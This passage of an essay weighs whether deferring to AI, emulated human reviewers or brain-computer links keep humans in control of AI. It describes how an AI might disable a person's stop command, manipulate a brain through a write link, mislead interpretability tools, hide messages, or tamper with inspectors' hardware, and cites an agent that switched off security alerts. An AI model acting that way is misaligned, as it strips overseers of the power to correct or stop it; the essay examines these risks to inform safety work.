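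Deferring to a better judge can also be a free choice. If a patient wants to get well and has good evidence that an AI diagnoses her illness more reliably than she or her doctor can, she serves her own aim by following its advice. Insisting on her own diagnosis would make her more independent but probably less healthy. Nobody thinks that passengers lose control of their lives by letting a pilot fly the plane. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a general version of this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by judging each case themselves. Shaw and Nave likewise accept that surrendering to a statistically superior system can be the best thing to do.

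This argument works well for diagnoses and other questions of fact. It is weaker for questions such as whether to forgive a friend, because there may be no agreed answer that the AI is more likely to reach. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

Even on questions of fact, a person who freely chooses to defer to an AI stays in control only if she can tell when to stop. The company behind a medical AI might replace the model with a worse one or start taking money from a drug maker, or a patient might begin to ask questions the AI answers less reliably. She can notice a problem without being a better diagnostician than the AI, because she can tell that she is still ill and can ask for a second opinion. But she needs some evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and she has to be willing to act on it.

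Heavy reliance on AI can damage people's judgment and their willingness to stop relying on it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes two who got stuck while using AI. They could have stopped using it when it was failing them, but they asked it for more help instead of changing how they used it or repairing their own understanding. Another student didn't fully trust an AI's suggestions but would still consider them because "it has better knowledge than me". Others felt ashamed of relying on AI, and the researchers think this gave them less reason to stop. The study's interviews can't show how common these responses are.

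### Advice that leaves people able to judge

Several designs reduce over-reliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that these worked, though in the original experiment people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that competes for users may therefore hesitate to adopt them.

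According to the same paper, explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. For example, a user told that a contract is invalid can check the claim if the AI points to the clause responsible. Three persuasive paragraphs on contract law might only make her more confident in the claim.

An AI advisor can also ask questions instead of answering them. MIT News describes research from 2026 in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at spotting fake news without it. An AI that questioned people about a story helped them learn more than one that gave them the answer. Questioning takes longer, so it suits queries that involve skills people want to keep.

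The feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment helped people tell right advice from wrong. They rejected wrong advice more often and accepted right advice more often (92% of the time, up from 88%). Outside a laboratory, feedback is often slow. Someone who chose between two jobs on an AI's advice may not know for years whether the choice was a mistake, and will never know how the other job would have turned out.

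Yuichi Mori, one of the doctors behind the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for lost skills. The trial he took part in does suggest a way to detect the loss. His team could see a decline only because the clinics switched the AI off on some days. But at the veterans' hospitals, the AI was associated with finding adenomas in about four more patients in every 100, so switching it off one day in twenty would mean missing them in about two patients in every 1,000. Clinics could avoid this by instead testing doctors on recorded examinations with the AI's marks hidden.

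## Would emulated human minds keep humans in control?

An emulation is a person's own mind running as software. Unlike the other types of merger, it doesn't require a separate AI, so the judgment could be entirely human, and a fast enough computer would let someone exercise it at machine speed. In principle, this would fulfil Musk's promise better than an implant could. But nobody can build an emulation yet, and whoever ran the computer would have extraordinary power over the emulated person.

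### How to emulate a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described the method that researchers still broadly follow.

1. *Preserve and scan.* After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. *Reconstruct the wiring.* Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.
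3. *Model the cells.* Researchers give every neuron and synapse equations for how it responds to signals and how it changes with experience.
4. *Run it.* A computer updates every cell many times a second and exchanges signals with a robotic or simulated body.
5. *Test it.* Researchers check whether the model's activity and behaviour match the original's.

Emulating a brain doesn't require anyone to know how it produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares emulation to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

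The method assumes that some level of detail is enough. Software that emulates an old games console copies what the circuits do to the stored bits and ignores the electric currents, because the currents affect the game only through the bits. Brain emulation will work only if the brain has a similar cut-off. Most experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop put it somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, but two thought that the states of protein complexes might matter too.

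An emulation must also produce the right behaviour for the right reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the person's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would remember the event or admit that it didn't.

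It would be hard to check whether an emulation is faithful. Friends could question an emulated person for an afternoon and find nothing wrong, but a good imitation might pass the same test. The imitation would behave differently from a faithful emulation in unfamiliar situations, which is where people would most want a trusted person's judgment.

### From worms to people

Researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals. The map sizes below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The worm and fly neuron counts come from The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the mouse count from Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, and the human count from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from an AI.

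| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | More than 125,000 | Complete for a female's brain and a male's central nervous system |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre with some 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104 |

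A wiring map made with an electron microscope shows which neurons connect, but it mostly leaves out which chemical messenger a synapse uses, which receptors pick it up and how easily a neuron fires. It also doesn't show how hormones and other signalling molecules change the behaviour of whole circuits. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under ordinary microscopes, and it can also label some of these molecules.

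Scientists have had the worm's wiring map for nearly four decades, but according to the 2026 memo, the best simulation of the worm reproduces only basic movements, can't learn, and isn't a copy of any particular worm. Recordings from living brains would help fill the gaps, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm.

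In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video that many people took to show an uploaded fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes a virtual fly that searches a sandpit for banana and stops to groom itself, while dots representing its brain flicker beside it. The company had connected a model based on the fly's wiring map to a simulated body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the result a work in progress and a first step.

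Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) criticizes viral posts about the fly for bypassing scientific scrutiny, and calls on researchers to agree on what would count as success. *The digital sphinx* is a more pointed response. It connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained the software between them to make the body walk like a fly. If a worm's wiring can make a fly's body walk after enough training, a walking simulated fly is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain.

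A human brain has nearly 700,000 times as many neurons as the fly model. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Schons, quoted in the memo, guesses the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory workers. AI can speed up the tracing of neurons, which used to be the most expensive part, but it can do little to shorten the time that chemicals need to soak into tissue.

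### A thousand hours for every hour

Even with a faster link to the brain, understanding is still the slow part. Emulation is the only type of merger that would speed up understanding, because the whole brain would run faster.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that emulations typically run at 1,000 times human speed. An emulated reviewer at that speed would have 1,000 hours to check each hour of AI work, or about six months of full-time employment. She would read 250,000 words a minute, so the million words a day that overwhelmed an ordinary reader would take her four minutes, or 40 minutes if the output grew tenfold.

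Extra time would not let her understand everything. At a line a second, she could read the whole Riemann proof in less than five hours, but she might still not see why the theorem is true. But six months would be plenty for most business plans, contracts and computer programs.

The speed is doubtful, at least on present hardware. According to the memo, one emulation running in real time would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its 170 trillion synapses in memory. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to exchange signals before each new step. In real time, the chips have 100 microseconds to complete a step. At five times human speed they have 20, and the calculation takes about 11 of those. At ten times they have only 10, which is less than the calculation needs. At 1,000 times they would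 have a tenth of a microsecond, but a single exchange between two computers takes about one microsecond.

The memo therefore predicts a limit of about five times human speed. The largest simulation so far, of 86 billion simplified neurons, ran 120 times slower than a real brain. Hanson assumes hardware designed for emulation, which might do much better than chips designed for AI. But he was describing a mature industry, and the first emulations would probably have to run on whatever hardware was available.

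The memo estimates that an emulated reviewer running at five times human speed would cost about $40,000 an hour. Five human experts at $200 an hour each would do the same amount of work in that hour for $1,000. Emulations would also be scarce. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026, and 1% of them would run only 20 emulations.

### Would her judgment still be hers?

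An emulated reviewer who works for 1,000 hours has to remember what she read on the first day, so the emulation needs correct rules for how synapses change with experience. These rules are the least understood part of the problem, and according to the memo, most attempts leave them out. Without them, an emulation might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

Slightly wrong rules could be worse than missing ones, because the errors might go unnoticed. Drugs and small genetic differences can alter people's mood, memory and style of thinking, and according to the memo, errors in the rules would probably have similar effects. The emulated person might be recognisable but have a different personality and learn differently, or she might be in effect drunk. Like the man whose stimulator made him ecstatic, she might be the last to realise that something was wrong.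 At 1,000 times human speed, she would live through a year of these changes in less than nine hours.

Even a perfect emulation would change over time, as people do. To address this, Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving the person's state once, testing copies of it thoroughly, and letting each copy work only briefly before deleting it and starting a fresh one. Every working copy would then have the values that the testers approved.

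But each fresh copy would also lack everything the last one had learned. If a copy began to suspect on Tuesday that an AI was hiding something, Wednesday's copy would have to start again. Tuesday's copy could leave a note, but Wednesday's would then be relying on a summary that somebody else might have edited. The choice is therefore between a reviewer who learns but may drift and one who stays the same but can't follow a slow deception. A sensible compromise would be to let one copy work for months and have fresh copies check her conclusions.

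The memo also questions whether an emulated human would be more trustworthy than an AI that developers had spent years designing and testing. A person's past is good evidence of how she behaves in ordinary life, but nobody has a record of how she behaves after waking up as one of 500 copies. Still, people know far more about the range of human motives than about the motives of a new AI. This is a real advantage of emulation, though biological reviewers share it.

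### Should emulations come before advanced AI?

Some people who worry about AI have wanted emulation to come first. In niplav's version of the argument, emulations would largely share human values, and fast ones could do years of research on AI safety while little time passed outside. This would help only if the emulations worked more on safety than on making AI stronger. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which covers joint work with Shulman, Salamon presents emulation as a possible step towards safe AI rather than a stable place to stop.

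Hanson had a different reason to develop emulation quickly. If it arrives while computers are still expensive, there will be few copies at first and society will have time to adjust. If it arrives late, when computers are cheap, copies of the first few people emulated could fill most of the world's jobs almost at once.

The usual reply is that research on emulation might produce brain-like AI first. Sandberg and Bostrom list AI among the uses of partial results. An engineer who understood how a patch of cortex learns could build a powerful system on the same principle without copying anyone's memories or conscience. Bostrom took this danger seriously in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He also noted that a world that developed emulations first would still face the arrival of advanced AI later, and so would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

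Both arguments have weakened since. The fear about brain-like AI now looks minor, because AI has advanced so far with little help from neuroscience. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The hope of getting emulations first also looks weaker, because AI agents can already do a day's programming while the best worm simulation can't learn. The memo predicts that the first human emulation would take at least six months, and probably more than a year, even if a very advanced AI took over the research, because somebody would still have to grow neurons, scan mice and check the results.

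Emulations could therefore arrive in time to supervise the most powerful AI only if governments halted AI development and kept it halted. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance that politics would then permit such a halt, which makes a 1% chance of both. These are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is sound. If governments could enforce a halt, there might also be enough time for ordinary human reviewers to do the work.

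### The owner of the hardware

An emulation can't leave the computer it runs on. Whoever controls that computer could copy, pause, edit or delete the emulation, and could decide what it sees and hears. Hanson imagines emulations sometimes entering simulated situations they can't tell from reality. He thinks this would make them more reliable, because an emulation facing an unusual temptation would suspect a test. But the same technique would let a dishonest owner show an emulated reviewer a fake laboratory in which the AI behaved well.

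Copying alone could corrupt a review. Suppose an honest emulated reviewer would reject a certain dangerous plan 95% of the time. As Sandberg and Bostrom note, noise can make copies of the same person behave differently, and the emulation's owner could make them differ more by changing the order of the documents. If he runs 100 copies and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. He can then keep that copy's signature and delete the other 99 copies. The copy that signed made up her own mind and was free to refuse, but her control was only nominal because the owner was almost certain to get approval from one copy or another.

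To prevent the abuse of copies, Hanson suggests that emulations might insist on physical bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in, and that the law could let them refuse to be copied. He also argues that enslaving emulations would bring little profit once free ones worked for very low wages. That is plausible for emulations who work as contract lawyers, but it doesn't cover an owner who wants a trusted person's signature from her copy, since the signature is valuable because she might refuse to give it.

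Shulman offers a better safeguard in his discussion of treaties between rival powers. Each side would contribute emulated inspectors to a joint team. The inspectors would run inside an openly published program that protected them from tampering, and everyone could examine what they saw and heard. Using such a team to review an AI would make it much harder for one party to run 100 copies in secret, because the others would see them running.

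Copying and deletion could allow inspections that are impossible today. Hanson describes short-lived copies of emulated minds that read private records, report only whether they found a violation, and are then deleted. A company could let such a copy examine all its secrets without exposing them. But the company and everyone else would still need to trust the computer running the copy. An AI that broke into that computer could alter the inspectors as easily as their files.

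### Selection among copies

Employers could get a compliant workforce without editing anyone's mind. In Hanson's 1994 essay, an emulated contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. If she will work for less than other lawyers, copies of her take their work until the wage falls to her minimum and she and her copies make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

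Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 emulated people refuse to be copied. The other one agrees, as do her copies, and their number doubles every month. After ten months there are 1,024 of her, slightly more than half the population. After 20 months there are more than a million, or 99.9%. Almost the whole population now has one person's values, even though nobody has changed their mind or lost control of their own life.

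Hanson expects this process to favour capable people who will work for little pay and who value life even when it is hard or short. Lenders would speed it up by looking for candidates with the most "pliable" values. Shulman expects it to go further and produce what he calls superorganisms, groups of related copies who will accept deletion for the sake of the group. For each task, such a group could copy its best worker at her most alert and delete the copy afterwards. In war, it could accept losing 90% of its members, since it could replace them from saved copies.

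In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge them again. If the group keeps only one version, it loses what the others learned. He argued that contracts and property rights would capture most of the benefits without requiring copies to be devoted to the group, because a mind could agree, before being copied, to the terms of the copy's life, including when it ends.

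Hanson's argument about size is stronger. Shared loyalty holds firms and families together much more easily than nations, and copying would extend this only to a limited degree. But he concedes in his reply that there would be some selection for people who peacefully accept such terms. A workforce selected this way may be content, and each worker may really have agreed, but it would be a poor source of reviewers, because a reviewer is useful only if she is willing to delay the work and annoy the people who pay for her.

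Selection could also work the other way. Shulman suggests choosing and testing the first emulations for benevolence, so that later copies inherit it. A public body could similarly choose reviewers for stubbornness. The copies would reflect the judgment of whoever wrote the selection test, so that person's control would matter more than any single copy's.

### Uploads that stop being human

A person running as software could also replace parts of her own mind. An emulated accountant who swapped her mental arithmetic for a calculator module would lose nothing she cared about. If she then replaced the part of her mind that weighs risks with one that earned her more money, her decisions would start to follow the new module's priorities.

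In a 2004 essay, "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom imagined uploads handing over more and more mental work in this way because standardised modules were more productive. Shulman summarises this as a warning that competition could remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. The work would continue, but there might be no conscious minds left doing it. Well before that point, the emulation would have lost its special advantage, because a mind with AI modules is again a person joined to an AI, which raises the same question of which part decides.

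Moravec reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in his 1992 essay "Pigs in Cyberspace". He compared an uploaded human among artificial minds to someone in a heavy diving suit among dolphins. Simulating the human's body and human ways of perceiving would take computing power that competitors could use for thinking. The uploaded human could keep up by discarding these one by one, but what remained would no longer be much like a human being.

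Hanson replies to such worries that brains are too complex for engineers to reorganise. Without understanding how a brain works, they can make only small adjustments to it. He therefore expects emulations to keep all the major human capacities, though they might lose some of their interest in art, sex or raising children. This is convincing for the world he describes, in which AI is less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive. It is much less convincing if advanced AI comes first, since the AI might work out how to rearrange a brain.

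Moravec's argument applies only to an upload who has to outperform artificial minds to afford her computer. An uploaded reviewer whose job is protected by law, as a judge's is, only has to be good enough to judge the artificial minds' work, so she could refuse every module and remain as slow and as human as she liked.

### Biological humans

If all these problems were solved, emulated people might understand the AI, make their own decisions and be able to stop it. Humans would then be in control in one sense, but the billions of people who still had bodies might have no say. Scanning destroys the brain, so most people would presumably not volunteer.

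In his 1994 essay, Hanson tells readers who don't want to be copied to get used to leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage". In his 2016 book, biological humans can no longer earn wages but grow rich from their investments, in an economy that may double every few weeks. He compares them to today's retirees, whom younger people rarely rob or kill. Emulations would feel gratitude toward biological humans, but not respect.

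Wealth would not by itself keep humans in control, and they would stay rich only as long as the emulations respected their property. Hanson argues that the emulations would do so if the two groups shared laws and traded with each other. Short people don't rise up against tall people, he points out, because the two are mixed throughout society, whereas violence is more common between groups that live apart.

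By that standard, fast emulations are worrying. To someone running at 1,000 times human speed, a biological colleague's one-minute pause would seem to last nearly 17 hours. Hanson expects emulations of different speeds to form separate cultures. Biological humans and fast emulations could share a legal system but rarely talk to each other.

Voting would be difficult too. If each copy had a vote, anyone who could afford a million copies could win an election. Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed might work better. But if biological people voted under the same rule, eight million emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as eight billion people.

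Biological humans could keep a veto over anything irreversible, such as a change to the constitution or the release of a new AI, but the emulations would have to wait for their decisions. If a parliament of biological humans took a week to debate an emergency, about 19 years would pass for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, and they might well decide they couldn't wait. At five times human speed, the same debate would seem to take five weeks, which is about as long as people are used to waiting for parliaments. A law that kept emulations near human speed would help biological people keep their say, but it would give up most of the extra time that made emulated reviewers attractive.

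## Does merging make an AI safe, or does it need a safe AI to begin with?

An emulated reviewer would still be checking a separate AI, whereas Musk has suggested that merging would make such checks unnecessary because people and the AI would be on the same side. Robert Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, quotes a 2016 interview in which Musk said that if anyone who wanted to could merge with AI, "we solve the control problem as well". The control problem is how to stop an AI much cleverer than people from acting against them.

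### A safety measure or a reward

Merging with AI has to work before a dangerous AI arrives if it is meant to make that AI safe. If somebody has already made AI safe by other means, merging is a reward that can wait for decades and that anyone can decline.

Musk has described merging both as a way to make AI safe and as a benefit people could get from AI that is already safe. Brown, in *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. ‘superintelligence’ to the brain*, reports him saying that Neuralink needs to succeed before digital superintelligence exists, which treats the merger as a safety measure. But Fortune (2022) quotes him saying that even if AI is benign, a brain interface would let people "go along for the ride".

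Altman's single team of humans and AI also depends on the AI being safe to begin with, because an AI that cares about its human teammates is already aligned. Somebody must therefore solve the hardest part of the problem before his merger can start.

In his safety claim, Musk also treats two dangers as one. The first is that a government or company uses an obedient AI to rule everybody else, and giving many people access to AI might help prevent that. The second is that the AI has aims of its own, and connecting a billion people to the same badly aligned AI would not correct those aims.

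### The dilemma

niplav makes the main case against merging as a safety measure. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. The AI is either aligned with the person or it isn't.
2. If it is aligned, merging adds little safety, because the AI would act in the person's interests anyway.
3. If it isn't aligned, and the person can change its actions or goals, it will achieve more of what it wants by taking that power away.
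4. A brain link gives it a better chance of doing so.

Merging is therefore either unnecessary for safety or dangerous.

The third step doesn't require the AI to dislike anyone. Suppose an AI gets 100 points if it finishes a plan and nothing if the person stops it, which she does one time in ten. The AI can expect 90 points if it leaves her alone, but it gets 98 if it can give up two points to disable her stop command.

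She might be safe if she were useful. If her knowledge raised the value of the plan to 115 points, the AI could expect 103.5 with her in place, compared with 98 without her. But it could expect 113 if it kept her knowledge and removed only her power to stop the plan. A link that writes to the brain might let the AI remove that power by changing what she wants.

niplav argues that people have some resistance to manipulation by speech, because other people have always tried to manipulate them that way, but that the brain has no comparable defence against signals sent straight to its neurons. A link that only reads the brain avoids this danger, though it would still let the AI learn about human psychology faster.

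### What the dilemma assumes

The third step assumes that the AI is a maximizer, a system that pursues a fixed goal and always prefers more of it. niplav acknowledges this assumption, explaining that the alternatives have no satisfactory mathematical description, and concedes that merging might help with another kind of AI. In the example, an AI that was content with any plan worth at least 85 points would have no reason to disable the stop command.

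AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The argument assumes that there will be superhuman systems that are goal-directed and have bad goals. Someone who doubts this has less reason both to fear merging with an AI and to seek a merger for protection.

The AI systems of 2026 don't clearly fit the description. Developers train them on text, tasks and people's ratings rather than writing a single goal into them. Claude Code also stops to ask its user questions, which would be odd for a system that tries to avoid interference.

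But an AI can weaken people's control without being a maximizer. The OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts was acting on a routine instruction. So the third step seems to hold today in a weaker form: an AI will sometimes remove a safeguard that gets in the way of its task. Anyone who connected such an agent to their brain would want an off switch the agent couldn't reach.

The first step is also too simple, because alignment comes in degrees. An agent that usually means well but sometimes misreads its instructions is neither fully aligned nor hostile. It has little reason to resist correction, so a person who corrects it does make it safer.

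For this middle group, niplav has another objection, which doesn't depend on maximizers. A person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect it and correct it, so a brain link would only speed this up. If the link made people twice as good at supervising, they would lose the advantage once the AI became twice as capable. At the rate METR's time horizons are growing, that would take less than four months. Time horizons are only a rough guide to how hard an AI is to supervise, but any one-off gain would eventually be lost if AI kept improving.

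Faster supervision alone would not resolve the dilemma. A merger would also have to change the AI's aims, reveal what the AI is hiding, limit what it can plan, or make people better at alignment research. niplav takes these possibilities seriously and, after collecting the arguments, valued brain-interface research for alignment about 50% more highly than before.

### Could brain signals teach an AI what people value?

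Long distinguishes merging from "alignment aid", the use of brain recordings as training data. AI systems learn about people mainly from what they write and choose. Recordings might supply more data from each hour of a person's time and show how people think as well as what they conclude. They might also give a richer signal of approval than a yes or no. Someone replying to his post suggested that recordings might capture a person's reaction on fifteen scales at once, such as how funny, disgusting or exciting something was, which nobody could do by introspection.

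Small experiments have since tested parts of this idea. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used EEG recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. Their model had to tell which of two sentences was more positive. It was right 79.3% of the time from the text alone and 82.9% with the EEG added. When they replaced the EEG with random noise, accuracy fell to 75.4%, so the brain data contributed something. But most of the accuracy came from the text, and judging whether a review is positive doesn't show whether the reader agrees with it.

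Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, came closer to measuring preferences. Ten people looked at AI-generated images, and a decoder distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied viewers with about 81% accuracy. Whenever it detected dissatisfaction, another AI rewrote the instructions and the generator made a new image. With GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92%.

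That figure compares the final image with the first attempt, so some of the gain may have come from trying again. The brain signal also didn't indicate what was wrong with a picture. If people are satisfied half the time, a yes-or-no signal that is 81% accurate carries about 0.3 bits, compared with one bit for a reliable button. The signal could still be valuable to people who can't press a button, the group that Zhang and colleagues want to help.

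Moral judgment is closer to what alignment needs. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, trained four language models, all small by current standards, on written moral examples, on brain scans of people judging moral scenarios, or on both. Adding the scans didn't improve the models' accuracy on a moral test or make their internal activity significantly more like the brain's. Karpov and colleagues think the field needs more data, and results from such small models don't rule out success with larger ones.

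### Is there a place in the brain where values sit?

If one brain region held a person's values, an AI could perhaps read them from there. The usual candidate is the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review, describes evidence that neurons there respond to the reward an animal expects, and that their response to a smell linked to a particular juice weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the region helps compare options.

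In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that this region, or any other part of the brain, routinely assigns options a value on a single scale. Activity that rises with value might instead reflect attention or preparation for a movement. People can also consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single ranking could produce. Hayden and Niv favour the view that people often form a preference at the moment they choose, in which case there may be no stored value for an AI to read.

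A large study in mice also counts against a single location. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 279 brain areas in 139 mice that turned a wheel to earn water. Responses to the reward were widespread. Responding to a reward isn't the same as valuing it, so the study doesn't settle the dispute. But even if the orbitofrontal cortex does compare values, most of the evidence is about food and drink, and we could infer little from it about what somebody thinks about justice.

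*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes further obstacles to learning a person's goals from brain data. The brain has many separate drives, which change over a lifetime and weaken as a person satisfies them. A thirsty woman wants the first glass of water far more than the fourth, so an AI's record of what she wants could be out of date within minutes. Brain data alone also may not show which goal the brain is pursuing, because models trained for different goals can predict the same brain activity equally well. In one study, a model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts.

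Mineault and colleagues also discuss a more selective plan by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He argues that human motives ultimately come from fairly simple innate circuits deep in the brain. Researchers would work out the circuits behind social and moral instincts and build edited versions of them into an AI. This might be a better use of neuroscience, but it doesn't require anyone to merge with an AI.

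### Knowing what people want is not enough

An AI could understand human values perfectly and still not act on them, just as a con artist can understand what his victim wants and still cheat him. In a 2023 comment on *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, niplav objects that alignment is hard mainly because nobody knows how to aim an AI at a chosen goal, and that AI's trouble understanding people is at most a secondary reason.

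Long's proposal partly answers this objection, because developers also use approval to shape an AI's behaviour, and a better signal might help them do so more accurately. But an AI trained to produce a brain signal learns to do whatever causes that signal. Users in the Claude study gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A brain signal might reflect their pleasure at being told they were right even more strongly than a thumbs-up did.

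More data could also make an AI less willing to accept correction. A commenter on Long's post raised this problem for designs in which an AI learns a person's goals by observing her. Such an AI lets her correct it because it is unsure what she wants. Once it is confident it can predict her wishes, it has no reason to listen when she tells it to stop. Ignoring her would be harmless if its prediction were right, but she most needs to stop it when the prediction is wrong.

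### Would the person see what the AI hides?

niplav describes two ways a connected person might supervise an AI directly. The AI could show her possible outcomes, read how desirable she finds each one, and look for ways to reach the best. Or she could follow its reasoning as it happens and object to suspicious steps, such as a message hidden inside innocent-looking text.

The first arrangement does not meet the independence condition, because she can rate only what the AI shows her. She might approve a hospital plan that halves the waiting list without knowing that it does so by striking patients off the list. Rating outcomes ten times as fast would not help her find this out.

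The second arrangement depends on whether the reasoning she sees is what determines the AI's actions. A brain interface connects to her brain, but it doesn't make the AI any more transparent. To see the AI's reasoning, she needs interpretability tools, which translate its internal activity into something people can understand. niplav warns that an AI that knew how these tools worked might change itself to make their output misleading. If the tools are reliable, she can read their output on a screen, without a brain interface.

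### A human planner

Another proposal, from niplav, is to replace the part of an AI that makes long-term plans with people enhanced by brain interfaces, leaving only short-term planning to the machine. This would address the third step of the dilemma directly, because an AI that plans only an hour ahead gains nothing by disabling someone who might interrupt it next week.

Present systems don't have a separate planner that engineers could remove, because the same neural network makes the plans and carries them out. Developers can get a similar effect by giving an agent short tasks and making it wait for a person to choose the next one, but users can already do that with a keyboard. The safety comes from restricting the AI, and the brain interface would at most make the human planner faster. The restriction also weakens as tasks get longer, because an agent that works on one task for a day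 has to make its own plans.

### Would smarter people solve the problem?

People might become better at alignment research without connecting their brains to an AI agent. An implant might let a researcher keep eleven things in mind instead of seven. This avoids the dilemma, because the smarter researcher would supervise the AI from outside.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains the appeal of enhancing humans. If alignment is too hard for the best human researchers, an AI smart enough to solve it would also be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check whether its solution worked. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), the writer tsvibt argues more generally for human intelligence amplification (HIA) on the grounds that more capable people get more of what they value. tsvibt concedes that this includes people who work on making AI more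 powerful, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* is about ways that enhancement might increase the risk.

Suppose that, at their current pace, AI developers will build a dangerous AI in five years and safety researchers will learn how to control it in six. If implants doubled everyone's speed, the developers would need two and a half years and the researchers three, so the dangerous AI would still come first. If only the safety researchers had implants, they would finish in three years, two years before the dangerous AI was built. niplav mentions that a company such as Neuralink could supply implants only to organisations that work on alignment. Neuralink is unlikely to do this now that it has connected its implant to Grok.

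Equal access to implants might still help if AI developers and safety researchers faced different limits. If a chip shortage meant that implants made developers only 25% faster, the developers would need four years, and the safety researchers would finish a year earlier. The case for enhancement therefore depends on whether limited human ability slows safety research more than it slows AI development.

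Smarter people might also change their minds about what to build. niplav is doubtful, because the researchers who make AI more powerful are already very intelligent and may instead lack wisdom. But niplav allows that these researchers may not have come across the arguments about risk, or may not have found them convincing. If so, greater intelligence could help them judge those arguments.

Enhancement may also come too late. A commenter on the sequel objected that enhancing people would take much longer than building superintelligence. tsvibt replied that there is a substantial chance we have enough time even for genetic methods, and that brain implants could in theory be much faster. A child born in 2027 from a genetically selected embryo would probably not be doing research before about 2050. An implant could help people who are already researchers, but nobody has yet built one that makes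 a healthy person more intelligent.

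## Would competition push the human part out?

Even if somebody builds an AI that is safe to merge with, and the person in the combination makes every important decision, the combination could lose to competitors who leave people out. Durability, the last of the five conditions for real control, requires people to stay in control even when giving it up would be cheaper or faster.

### The bottleneck argument

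The machine half of a merged mind can improve every year, while the brain stays much the same. Eventually the brain adds little and slows the whole system down, so whoever removes it outcompetes those who don't.

In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis estimates that a brain processes about 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each and 10 bits per second per connection. A hand-held machine that stored one bit on every atom could process about 10<sup>40</sup>. If the two merged, the brain would do roughly one part in a trillion trillion of the processing. Sotala and Yampolskiy report in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) that de Garis concluded merging was pointless, because the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. He expected atomic-scale storage by about 2020, which was much too early, but his argument works even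 if the machine's advantage is far smaller.

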